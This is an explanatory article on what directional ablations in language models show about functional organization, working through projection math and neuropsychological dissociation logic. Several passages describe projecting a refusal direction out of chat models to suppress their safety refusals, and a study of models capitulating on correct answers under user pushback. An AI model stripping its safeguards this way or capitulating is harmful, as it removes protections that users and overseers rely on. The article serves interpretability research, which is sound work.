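# What directional ablations in language models can and cannot show about functional organization

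## What a directional ablation does and what it is used to argue

In a directional ablation, an experimenter removes one direction from a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, as the model runs, and compares its behavior with and without the change. If removing a direction that tracked formality stops the model from writing formally, that is evidence about how it produced formal writing before. Researchers use such results to study functional organization, meaning which internal mechanisms serve which abilities and which mechanisms several abilities share. Neurologists have reasoned similarly since the nineteenth century, inferring the brain's organization from what patients can and cannot do after damage to part of it.

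The method took its present form in 2024, in work by Andy Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests. Many later experiments are also about refusal, but the results are hard to interpret for the same reason with any behavior. Removing a direction often changes behaviors other than the one the experimenter chose it for. Such a side effect may mean that the two behaviors depend on the same mechanism, or only that the model works badly when its internal state is altered. Telling these apart first requires knowing what the operation does to the model.

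### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. Each token's running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream.

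A survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes this out as a sum. Leaving aside a normalization step that rescales the vector before each part reads it, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + ... + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's initial vector, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k added, and m_k is what its MLP added.

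Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe two consequences of this structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. First, whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 5 can pass information straight to an MLP in layer 60. Second, the stream has no preferred axes. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The 500th number in the vector therefore has no particular reason to mean anything by itself. In real models, single coordinates matter somewhat more than this theory allows. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that normalizes each dimension separately.

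If single coordinates are not the natural unit, directions are an obvious candidate. A direction is a unit vector r in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or behavior. For an activation x, the dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this number tracks how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of r to x makes the model behave as though the concept were more strongly present. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which says this is the best description of every concept, from a weak form, which says it holds for some. The weak form has considerable support, but there are counterexamples to the strong form, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that steers a behavior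 may not be the only or complete representation of that behavior. An ablation removes the direction that the experimenter found, so the model may still represent the concept in some other way.

### Estimating a direction

The usual estimate is a difference in means. Suppose the concept is formality. The experimenter writes two sets of prompts. The formal set has hedges such as "it appears that", nouns in place of verbs, and passive constructions, while the casual set has slang, interjections, emojis and loose spelling (these are the marks by which *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a paper on rewriting text between styles, separates formal from informal English). The experimenter then runs the model on every prompt and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, commonly the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. With m_formal and m_casual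 for the average activations over the two sets,

d = m_formal - m_casual

r = d / |d|

Dividing by the length |d| makes r a unit vector. Averaging roughly cancels out topics and names that vary at random within each set, leaving the systematic differences between the sets.

The direction r also reflects differences the experimenter did not intend. If the formal prompts came from legal letters and the casual ones from chat about football, r would point partly from football to law. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of prompts matters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer because the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. For each cause, they built 64 pairs of prompts that share a template and differ in the part that should trigger abstention. For example,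 both prompts might ask who wrote a novel, one giving a real title and the other an invented one. The researchers also computed directions the older way, from two independently collected sets of prompts. The directions from matched pairs had consistently larger effects on how often the model abstained.

A difference in means also treats a concept as the same shift for every input. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations for a single concept often fall into clusters. An average shift may then fit none of the clusters well. Formality may be such a case. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) looked for informal language inside Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into features from a large learned dictionary (here 131,072 features). The signal for slang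 was spread over many features, and most of the strongest ones were specific to one language. However, 9 features at one layer and 10 at another recurred in English, Hebrew and Russian. Steering with these shared features changed how formal the output was, even in six languages not used to find them. A single formality direction would therefore probably capture part of how the model represents formality but miss a fair amount of it.

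### The projection

Once r is fixed, the ablation replaces each activation x with

x' = x - r(r·x)

The number r·x is the amount of x along r, and r(r·x) is the component of x in that direction. Subtracting this component leaves only the part of x at right angles to r. Since r·r = 1, the new activation x' satisfies r·x' = r·x - r·x = 0 for every x.

Three dimensions are enough for an example, though real streams have thousands. Take r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (5, 0, 2). Then

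r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3

r(r·x) = (1.8, 2.4, 0)

x' = (5, 0, 2) - (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (3.2, -2.4, 2)

The third coordinate is still 2 because its axis is at right angles to r. The second coordinate was zero and is now -2.4, because r runs partly along the second axis and removing the component along r means subtracting a multiple of r. If some part of the model reads the second coordinate for a purpose unrelated to formality, it now receives a nonzero value that the ablation introduced. Ablation can therefore have side effects even when the experimenter applies it correctly. The formula also sets the component to zero instead of to its average value, which may push the activation further from anything the model normally produces.

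The experimenter has to choose where to apply the projection. Projecting at a single layer clears r from the stream at that point, but later layers can write it back. For that reason, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, estimated a direction at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and projected it out at all 80 layers. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, project at three points in every layer, namely at its input, between attention and MLP, and at its output. Applying one layer's direction at all the others makes sense because every layer uses the same stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives this reason for treating such a direction as global. However, layer 70 may not use that direction for the same purpose as layer 40.

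The ablation can also be built into the weights. Each part of a layer writes to the stream through a final matrix W. Replacing W with W - r(rᵀW), where rᵀ is r written as a row, prevents that part from writing anything along r. If nothing that writes to the stream can write along r, the stream never has a component along r, because it is the sum of those writes. In the usual design, where nothing rescales an update before the addition, this gives the same activations as projecting after every write, but the change is stored in the model file, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs.

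Partial ablation removes only a fraction a of the component:

x' = x - a r(r·x)

With a = 0.5, the example gives (4.1, -1.2, 2). The two versions have different effects at this strength. At full strength, projecting twice does the same as projecting once. At half strength, each projection halves what is left, so ten successive projections shrink a component written before them to 1/1024 of its size, while a half-strength change to the weights halves each write only once. Two experiments with a reported strength of 0.5 may therefore change the model in very different ways. Partial ablation also differs from steering, in which the experimenter adds a fixed multiple of r to every activation. Steering can create a large component along r in an input that had none, whereas a projection with a between 0 and 1 can only shrink an existing component.

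### How this differs from a lesion

Earlier ablation work was closer to the neurological model. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced individual units in image-recognition networks by holding their activity at a fixed value. Each unit is a part of the network, with its own incoming and outgoing connections. The results gave some reason for caution about inferring function from activity, because how selectively a unit responded to one class of image was a poor guide to how much its loss hurt the network. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and -0.428 in networks for small photographs.

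Attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer read from the residual stream and write to it, each through its own subspaces, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes. Any component whose writing subspace is not orthogonal to a direction r contributes to the stream's value along r, and any whose reading subspace is not orthogonal to r depends on that value. Ablating an attention head removes everything that head writes, while ablating r removes only the part along r from what all the components write. A directional ablation therefore has no location among the model's components, as a lesion has in a patient's brain, and can be located only by the layers at which the experimenter applied it. It may be more like a drug that blocks one kind of signal throughout the brain than like a stroke, though the comparison is imperfect.

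A directional ablation gives the experimenter more control than neurologists have when they study strokes. Stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than functional boundaries, and it differs from patient to patient. There is seldom a good record of the patient's earlier abilities, and the brain reorganizes in the months after the stroke. A directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, within rounding error, and switching it off restores the original model. The experimenter can also run the same prompts through the intact model, the ablated model and a model with a different direction removed, as many times as needed.

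Numerical precision can affect whether a result repeats. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running their models at reduced precision changed about one in ten of the labels they assigned to conversations, so both arms of a comparison have to use the same arithmetic. The ablation removes r exactly, but whether r represents formality is as uncertain as the procedure that produced it.

### Five claims of rising strength

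Researchers use ablations to support claims that differ a good deal in strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. Removing the direction changes the behavior. This adds a causal fact to what observation alone can provide, but the fact concerns the altered model.
2. The direction contributes to the behavior in normal operation. This adds a statement about the intact model.
3. The contribution is selective. This adds that other behaviors depend on the direction much less, or not at all.
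4. Two abilities share a mechanism, or have separate ones. This adds a second ability and moves the claim from the direction to the machinery behind it.
5. The model is divided into modules. This adds generality: abilities at large fall into groups, each with machinery largely its own.

An experiment by Jalal-Kamali illustrates the first of these with a behavior other than refusing harmful requests. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests set in ordinary situations, with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis. On 42 of them it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The difference in mean activations between those items and the rest gave a direction, which was fitted on one half of the items and tested on the other, and then the reverse. Ablating this direction cut the clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. When a random direction was ablated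 instead, the counts were 19 and 23. The random ablation did have an effect, since it changed the wording of most answers. This comparison is a specificity control, which shows the effect of disturbing the model in general. It is somewhat lenient here because a random direction in 8,192 dimensions usually captures only a small part of the activation, so removing it disturbs the model less.

Jalal-Kamali also added the direction in graded amounts, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0 to 86 percent. Together with the ablation, this makes it likely that the intact model uses the direction. It does not establish sufficiency as Barez and colleagues define it, which requires the component to reproduce the behavior with everything outside it set to reference values. Adding a direction to an otherwise working model is an easier test.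 Since 9 and 5 clarifying questions remained after the ablation, the direction accounts for most of the behavior at best.

An activation can also contain information that the model does not use. Aamir and Bin Adil studied capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They scored each candidate direction by how well it separated conversations in which the model capitulated from those in which it kept its answer, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect, and required a score of at least 0.70. In Qwen2.5-7B the direction scored 0.778, and ablating it lowered the rate of reversals by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama-3.1-8B the direction scored 0.710, and ablating it had no detectable effect, although the confidence interval includes reductions of up to two points. Both models had a direction that separated the conversations, but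 there is evidence only in Qwen that the model relied on it.

Showing that an ablation is selective requires measuring its effects on other behaviors. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score as the size of the effect on the target behavior divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviors. If an ablation lowers formality, the target, by 30 points, arithmetic by 2 and translation by 3, the score is 30/35, or about 0.86. If a test of factual recall is added and falls by 15 points, the score drops to 30/50, or 0.6, even though the model hasn't changed. Selectivity is therefore always relative to the behaviors tested. Jalal-Kamali's ablation results cover only one behavior, so they leave open whether the ablation is selective.

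Most disputes about side effects concern the inference from a side effect to a shared mechanism. Itai and colleagues found that steering along the direction for one cause of abstention also changed abstention for the other causes. They concluded that the directions have a component in common, and confirmed this by measuring the angles between them. This conclusion is modest and concerns only the directions. A mechanism, as the term is used here, includes the heads and MLPs that write a signal and those that respond to it. Two directions can overlap even if different components write to and read from each one. Steering along one direction would then change both behaviors, even though their mechanisms are largely separate.

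Ablating one or two directions could not establish that a whole model is divided into modules. That claim needs a pattern across many abilities and many interventions, and directional ablation is poorly suited to finding one because each direction cuts across all the components that might make up a module. Evidence about how components are connected bears on the claim more directly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* counts two components as connected when the subspace one writes to and the subspace the other reads from align far more than expected by chance. A map of these connections could show whether components form groups, which the behavior of an ablated model can at most suggest.

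## One ability changes and another does not

The simplest test of selectivity compares performance on two tasks. If removing a direction changes performance on task A but not on task B, the result is a single dissociation. If performance on both tasks changes, the result is an association. Both terms come from neuropsychology, where researchers have argued for decades about how much each result shows.

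The patient HM is an example of a single dissociation. After surgeons removed tissue from both of his medial temporal lobes, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forward and five backward. His case doesn't show that the two kinds of memory have separate mechanisms. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that the leading model of the time could account for HM with a mechanism that was largely shared. In that model, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed and something more. The surgery might have removed only the additional part. A single dissociation therefore shows at most that the impaired ability depends on something that the spared ability doesn't need, or needs less.

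Associations are weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Brain damage often affects two separate mechanisms only because they are next to each other. Similarly, if a formality direction also points partly toward law, as in the earlier example of the legal letters, removing it may change both the model's tone and its answers to legal questions, even if the model handles the two separately.

### What the inference assumes

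Both results come from an altered system, so we need further assumptions to learn anything about the intact one. One, which the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza called transparency, is that a patient's cognitive system is fundamentally the normal one except for a local modification (quoted in Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017, *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*). In Max Coltheart's version, subtractivity, damage can impair or delete components but cannot introduce new ones.

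Critics object that brains reorganize after damage. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that a change in brain activity need not mean a change in cognitive organization. For example, patients with damage to a left-hemisphere region for recognizing written words often show extra activity in the matching region on the right when they read. They may be relying on a route that existed before the damage but contributed little to reading.

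In this respect, the subtractivity assumption is safer for a language model than for a patient, because no training follows the ablation and the model cannot develop new mechanisms. But removing a component along r isn't quite the same as removing information. Suppose the component averages 6 on formal prompts and 2 on casual ones. The ablation sets it to 0 for both, which may affect later layers as extremely casual text would. The ablation would then fix the formality signal at an unusual value rather than simply remove the model's knowledge of formality. Setting the component to 4, the average over both sets, might better satisfy the assumption.

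The other assumption is that damage has only local effects, so the undamaged components keep working as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. If processing is distributed and interactive, damage in one place changes what happens elsewhere. Farah reanalyzed three selective impairments, including a loss of knowledge about living things, and found that dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of normal function in each case.

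Locality fails for a directional ablation because the model rescales the residual stream according to its size before each attention or MLP step. In the earlier example, x = (5, 0, 2) has length 5.39 and the ablated x' = (3.2, -2.4, 2) has length 4.47. The projection leaves the third coordinate at 2, but dividing by the length gives 0.37 before the ablation and 0.45 after it. A component that reads only the third coordinate therefore receives a signal about 20 percent stronger. The effect grows with the share of the activation that lies along r. If the component along r has a tenth of the activation's length, removing it makes everything else 0.5 percent larger after rescaling, and if it has half the length, 15 percent larger. Locality may therefore be a much better approximation for some directions than for others.

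Even when an ablation impairs only one ability, the intact system may have used the missing part for others too. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained small networks to classify logical arguments and then silenced one internal unit at a time. In one network, silencing a particular unit caused 96 errors on each of two kinds of "if ... then" argument and none on arguments of the form "not both". Yet in the intact network, the unit responded to both forms, which could not be inferred from the errors alone. Other units could presumably handle "not both" without it.

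### How one mechanism can produce a single dissociation

The standard objection to single dissociations is that one task may be harder than the other. Davies cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude from this that common and rare words have separate reading systems. Shallice calls such a pattern a resource artifact, in which both tasks draw on one resource but need different amounts of it.

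Suppose that performance on task A falls in proportion to the resource, while task B needs only 60 percent of it for a perfect score and declines in proportion below that:

| Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 80 | 100 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 |
| 40% | 40 | 67 |
| 20% | 20 | 33 |

An ablation that leaves 60 percent of the resource lowers the score on A by 40 points and does not change the score on B. This is a clean single dissociation, even though both tasks rely entirely on the same resource. Such performance curves are realistic. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, note that performance on well-practiced tasks commonly stays near its maximum until a person has lost much of the underlying capacity, and then drops sharply.

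A researcher studying a stroke patient usually sees only one row of this table. In a language model, an experimenter can ablate the direction at several partial strengths and check whether B starts to fall once A has fallen far enough. If B remains level up to full ablation, a shared resource becomes less likely but is still possible, because removing one direction may leave some of the resource intact.

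The measures themselves can also hide an effect on B. A model that scores 27 percent on a test with four options has almost nothing to lose, since guessing gives 25 percent. At the other end, a model may have so much to spare that a real loss never reaches its answers. Consider questions with two possible answers, where the model's internal score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the wrong one by a margin m. The probability of the correct answer is then

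P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(-m))

Suppose an ablation lowers m by 2 on every question. The probability of a correct answer then falls from 73 to 27 percent on a task where m was 1, and from 99.3 to 95.3 percent on a task where m was 5. If the model always gives its more likely answer, accuracy drops from 100 percent to zero on the first task and stays at 100 percent on the second. The ablation lowered the margin equally on both tasks, but it looks selective because accuracy changes only when the margin's sign flips. Experimenters can check for this by recording the margins as well as the answers.

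Jernigan, Gamst and colleagues (2003), in *More "mapping" in brain mapping*, argue that a dissociation may arise because one measure is more sensitive than the other. They also criticize treating an effect just above the significance threshold as different in kind from one just below it. If the threshold is a t-value of 3.5, effects with t-values of 3.5 and 3.0 fall on different sides of it, but the difference between them is not significant.

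Showing that an ablation affected ability A more than ability B requires a test of the difference between the two effects. It is not enough to find a significant effect on A and a non-significant one on B. Even experienced researchers commonly make the mistake of treating this as sufficient. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 79 that made this mistake and 78 that used the correct procedure.

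The effects on A and B need careful comparison when the two have different scales. Bates and colleagues recommend judging a dissociation against how the two measures normally vary together. An experimenter could measure this in a language model by ablating many random directions of matched strength and recording the changes in A and B each time. Suppose both changes have a standard deviation of 4 points. If they are uncorrelated, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a gap of 6 points after ablating r is unremarkable. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap is only 1.8 points, and a 6-point gap would be very unusual.

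### Showing that an effect is negligible

A single dissociation also includes the claim that B did not change, which a non-significant result cannot establish. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that the effect may be absent, or the study may have been too small or noisy to detect it. An equivalence test can show that the effect is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero.

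The experimenter first chooses bounds, say 5 points in either direction, within which a change in B would be negligible. The usual procedure then consists of two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that B fell by 5 points or more and one against the hypothesis that it rose by 5 points or more. If D is the measured change and SE its standard error, then in a large sample both tests succeed at the 5 percent level when

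(D + 5) / SE > 1.645 and (D - 5) / SE < -1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for D to lie entirely between -5 and 5. If B falls by 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from -4.5 to 0.5, so the experimenter can rule out a change of 5 points. With a standard error of 3, the interval runs from -6.9 to 2.9, and a fall of 5 points remains possible. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the more precise one is evidence that the ablation spared B.

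Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that an effect can be both statistically significant and negligible. A very large study, for example, may detect a 1-point fall in an ability with confidence and also show that the fall is too small to matter. For a claim about selectivity, the ability would still count as spared.

The conclusion depends heavily on the bounds, so experimenters should choose them before seeing the results. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle, which researchers suspect it does by making the muscle more acidic. They know from earlier work that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units. If they can show that the actual change was within 0.1 units, acidity cannot fully explain the loss of force. An ablation study could set its bounds in the same way, by working out how far B should fall if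 it relied on the direction as much as A does. If the bounds were much narrower than that fall, a change in B that stayed within them would be evidence that B relies on the direction less than A does.

### Theory of mind and ratings of mind

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and several universities, shows how these problems arise in practice. Developers train chat models not to claim that they are conscious. In people, the ability to attribute minds to things is related to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. The researchers were concerned that, if the same is true of models, this training might also damage their theory of mind.

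Kim and colleagues tested three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In each, they estimated a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests and projected it out of the residual stream, which suppresses refusal. They treated the ablated model as a stand-in for one without safety training. The direction had little to do with minds. An automated rating gave 97.7 percent of the 260 harmful requests the lowest possible score for attributing human qualities to an AI, so any change in how the models rate minds is a side effect.

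The models rated, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds, intentions, emotions and the like. They answered each question 100 times with the direction intact and 100 times with it ablated. Ablation raised the average ratings by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for devices such as robots and cars, 2.32 for natural things such as mountains and the ocean, and 1.62 for animals. The models' ratings of their own consciousness rose by 2.10. All of these increases were highly significant, but their size varied. When the models answered without reasoning first, self-rated consciousness rose by 6.69 points in Gemma-2-2B and only 0.22 in Gemma-2-9B.

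The tests of theory of mind have right answers. In one SimpleToM item, a shopper puts a can of soup containing broken glass in her basket, and the model has to predict whether she will pay for it or report the problem. HI-ToM concerns objects that people move and tell each other about. MoToMQA has statements about story characters, some about their mental states and some about plain facts. MMLU, a general knowledge test, served as a comparison. None of the changes in average scores was statistically significant. The largest was a fall of 4.17 points on HI-ToM (p = .063), or 25 fewer correct answers out of 600 (200 questions put to each of three models).

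The paper and its supplement contain no equivalence test, but the supplement gives the standard errors, from which 90 percent intervals follow. Taking bounds of 5 points as an example:

| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | 90% interval | Within 5 points of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | +0.8 | -1.9 to 3.4 | Yes |
| MMLU | +2.1 | -0.6 to 4.8 | Yes |
| MoToMQA, mental states | +2.4 | -3.8 to 8.5 | No |
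| MoToMQA, facts | +3.8 | -2.4 to 10.0 | No |
| HI-ToM | -4.2 | -8.3 to 0.0 | No |

By this standard, the ablation spared performance on SimpleToM and MMLU, but the other results are inconclusive. The mental-state part of MoToMQA has only 70 questions, and with a standard error of 3.7 points, a true fall of 5 points would have reached significance only about a quarter of the time. The p-value for HI-ToM is uncertain because the standard error in the supplement implies about .10 rather than .063, but the interval includes a fall of 5 points with either value. There is some reason to doubt that the fall on HI-ToM is real, because scores rose by 2 points after ablation when the models answered without reasoning first.

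The contrast between the two kinds of measure is large. Ratings rose by 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 23 percent of the scale, while even the bottom of the HI-ToM interval is a loss of only about 8 percent. The usual resource artifact also explains this poorly, because it predicts a loss on the more demanding task, and here the ratings increased.

A bigger difficulty is that Kim and colleagues compare a rating tendency with an accuracy score. If ablation made a model more inclined to agree with whatever a question suggests, all its ratings would rise. Its accuracy on a true-or-false test might hardly change, however, because it would judge more true statements correctly and more false ones incorrectly. Ratings also rose for mountains and the wind, which fits this explanation. Ratings for humans rose by only 0.74, which may count against it, or those ratings may already have been close to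 the maximum.

A control question with no mental content, such as how durable a robot is, would help to settle this. Kim and colleagues wrote such questions about the same things for another analysis, but they did not report how the ablated models rate durability. If those ratings also rose by two points, the effect would have little to do with minds.

The study also has no random-direction ablation, so it doesn't show how much an arbitrary disturbance of the same strength would raise the ratings. General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MMLU scores stayed steady. However, the researchers accepted only candidate directions whose removal barely changed the models' outputs on harmless prompts. This reduces the risk of disturbance, but it also favors directions that spare ordinary abilities, so the selection partly explains why those abilities were spared.

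In the other analysis, Kim and colleagues computed directions for safety, for attributing minds and for correct theory-of-mind answers in the Llama-3-8B chat model and in the base model it was trained from. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. From the base model to the chat model, the similarity between safety and mind attribution fell by 0.167 on average over the 32 layers, while the similarity between safety and theory of mind rose by 0.001. The questions about durability and similar properties produced no significant shift, which is some evidence against a general tendency to agree.

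This evidence comes from only one of the three models, and its safety direction is not the one that the researchers ablated. They computed this direction from refusing and compliant answers, and the ablated one from harmful and harmless requests. The significance tests also treat the 32 layers as independent observations, although each layer's stream contains most of what was in the previous one, so the p-values are probably too small.

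Kim and colleagues conclude that attributing minds is "behaviorally and mechanistically dissociable" from theory of mind. Their ablation clearly supports the weakest of the five claims set out earlier, that removing the direction changes the behavior, in this case the ratings. The direction plausibly also lowers these ratings in normal operation, and the cosine analysis is consistent with this, but they did not test whether adding the direction lowers the ratings further. The SimpleToM and MMLU results support the claim of selectivity, which remains open for the other tests.

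The study does not establish that the two abilities have separate mechanisms. That would require at least a second ablation with the reverse pattern, lowering theory-of-mind scores without changing the ratings, and Kim and colleagues ablated only one direction. Both abilities could depend on the same internal representation of mental states, with the ablated direction affecting only whether the model affirms that a chatbot has mental states. Removing that direction would then raise the ratings and leave theory of mind intact, as they found.

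## Two opposite dissociations and the inference to separate mechanisms

A second case with the reverse pattern answers the objection that one task may be harder, because the same task can't be the easier one both times. Patient KF showed the reverse of HM's pattern. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but scored normally on long-term learning. The model of memory that could account for HM ruled out KF's pattern, and Davies reports that Tim Shallice at first called that pattern "theoretically impossible". The case helped turn researchers toward models in which long-term memory has its own route.

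Together, HM and KF form a double dissociation. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 for two patients with damage in different places, one of whom fails at task A and manages task B, while the other manages A and fails at B. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the condition about places. In a language model, the equivalent is that one ablation impairs A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A, as with these invented scores:

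| | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 90 |
| Direction r1 removed | 50 | 89 |
| Direction r2 removed | 91 | 55 |

### Why one shared resource cannot produce this

Suppose both scores depend on a single resource, and having more of it never lowers either score. Score A is lower with r1 removed than with r2 removed (50 against 91), so removing r1 must leave less of the resource than removing r2 does. But score B is lower with r2 removed (55 against 89), which by the same reasoning implies the opposite. No single resource of this kind can therefore produce the scores in the table, however differently the two tasks depend on it.

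The argument compares scores on one task under two ablations, which means reading down the columns. It is tempting to read along the rows instead, and to look for one ablated model that is better at A and another that is better at B. Shallice showed that this isn't enough. Suppose that A holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while B declines steadily:

| Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
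|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 |

With 70 percent of the resource left, performance is far better on task A than on task B, but with 40 percent left, it is better on B than on A. The rows show opposite dissociations, yet a single resource explains both, and performance at 40 percent is worse on both tasks. Ablating one direction can easily do more of the same damage than ablating another, because one may carry a much larger share of the activation.

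Requiring the spared score to be in the normal range doesn't fully solve the problem either. If normal means 90 or above, scores on the two tasks of 91 and 89 under one ablation and 89 and 91 under the other meet the definition, although differences of 2 points are probably noise. Davies therefore treats the comparison between patients as the crucial one. For ablations, this means the two ablated models should differ significantly on each task, and the model that does better on one task should do worse on the other.

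### One process that helps one task and hurts the other

The argument assumed that more of the resource never lowers a score. Some of the behaviors that interest researchers in language models trade off against each other, and for these the assumption fails. Suppose a model has one internal level of caution, p, which runs from 0 to 100. Spotting dangerous requests takes a high level, and helping with ordinary requests takes a low one:

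caution score = 2p, up to a maximum of 100

compliance score = 2(100 - p), up to a maximum of 100

The intact model has p = 50 and scores 100 on both. One ablation lowers p to 20. Another removes something that normally suppresses caution, which raises p to 80.

| | Level p | Caution | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| First ablation | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Second ablation | 80 | 100 | 40 |

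This is a perfect double dissociation, and it also passes the test of reading down the columns, yet only one variable changed. Henson (2011) argues more generally in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that opposite effects on two measures are not evidence for a second process if one measure may rise with the first process while the other falls.

Sometimes one of the two behaviors is little more than the absence of the other. In Jalal-Kamali's steering experiment, clarifying questions became more common, so replies without one must have become rarer by the same amount. If someone reported "asking" and "answering directly" as two behaviors, the direction would appear to affect them in opposite ways, but the second percentage is just 100 minus the first. Refusing and complying are often related like this, which makes them a poor pair for a double dissociation.

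### Reversed association

A stricter test works for behaviors that trade off. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which they defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks, meaning that the two scores move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others.

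This takes at least three conditions, since two conditions allow only one comparison. The intact model and two ablated ones are enough:

| | Caution | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70 | 70 |
| r1 removed | 40 | 90 |
| r2 removed | 50 | 50 |

Removing r1 lowers caution and raises compliance, while removing r2 lowers both. If a single process controlled both scores, and each score either always rose or always fell as that process strengthened, the scores would always move together or always move in opposite directions. The two ablations show both patterns, so under that assumption at least two processes must be involved. For example, r1 might set the level of caution, while r2 might carry information about what the user wants, which the model needs both to detect danger and to help.

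Experimenters can create many more conditions by removing each direction at several partial strengths, then plot compliance against caution. If one process produces both scores, the points should lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls, apart from sampling error. With 200 separate prompts per condition, the difference between scores of 50 and 70 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The 20-point differences in the table would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance, but a 5-point bend in the curve easily could.

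Henson shows that we can't establish two processes by removing r1, removing r2, and removing both, then checking whether the effects on one behavior are additive. A single process that responds to the sum of two influences also gives additive effects, and a single nonlinear process can give almost any interaction between them, including one in which the effect of removing r1 changes sign when r2 is also removed. Inferring two processes requires at least two measures.

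A reversed association still supports less than one might hope. Dunn and Kirsner held that it requires processes that vary independently of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, found a counterexample. Let one process have strength p, let a second process depend entirely on the first and have strength -p², and let a task need both, so that its score is

score = p - p²

The score is 0.16 at p = 0.2, 0.25 at p = 0.5, and 0.09 at p = 0.9. It rises and then falls, even though increasing either process alone would always raise it. If another task depends only on the first process, its score rises throughout. The two tasks then show a reversed association, although the first process fully controls the second process.

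Kadlec and van Rooij worked through seven possible arrangements of one or two processes. A reversed association implies that the processes are independent only if every relation runs in the same direction, and even then both tasks may use both processes. So the pattern is good evidence for more than one process, but it doesn't show that two abilities have separate mechanisms.

Directional ablations also give reason to doubt that scores always move in one direction as a process changes. Compliance might rise as the component for caution shrinks, then drop once the activation is so unusual that the model writes nonsense. The plot would bend, but the second process causing the bend would be general disturbance, which is rarely the process experimenters are looking for.

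### Networks without separate modules

A double dissociation rules out the explanation that both tasks depend on a single resource, with performance on each improving as that resource increases. It might still arise when both tasks use the same two resources in different proportions. David Plaut showed in 1995 that this can happen in a neural network.

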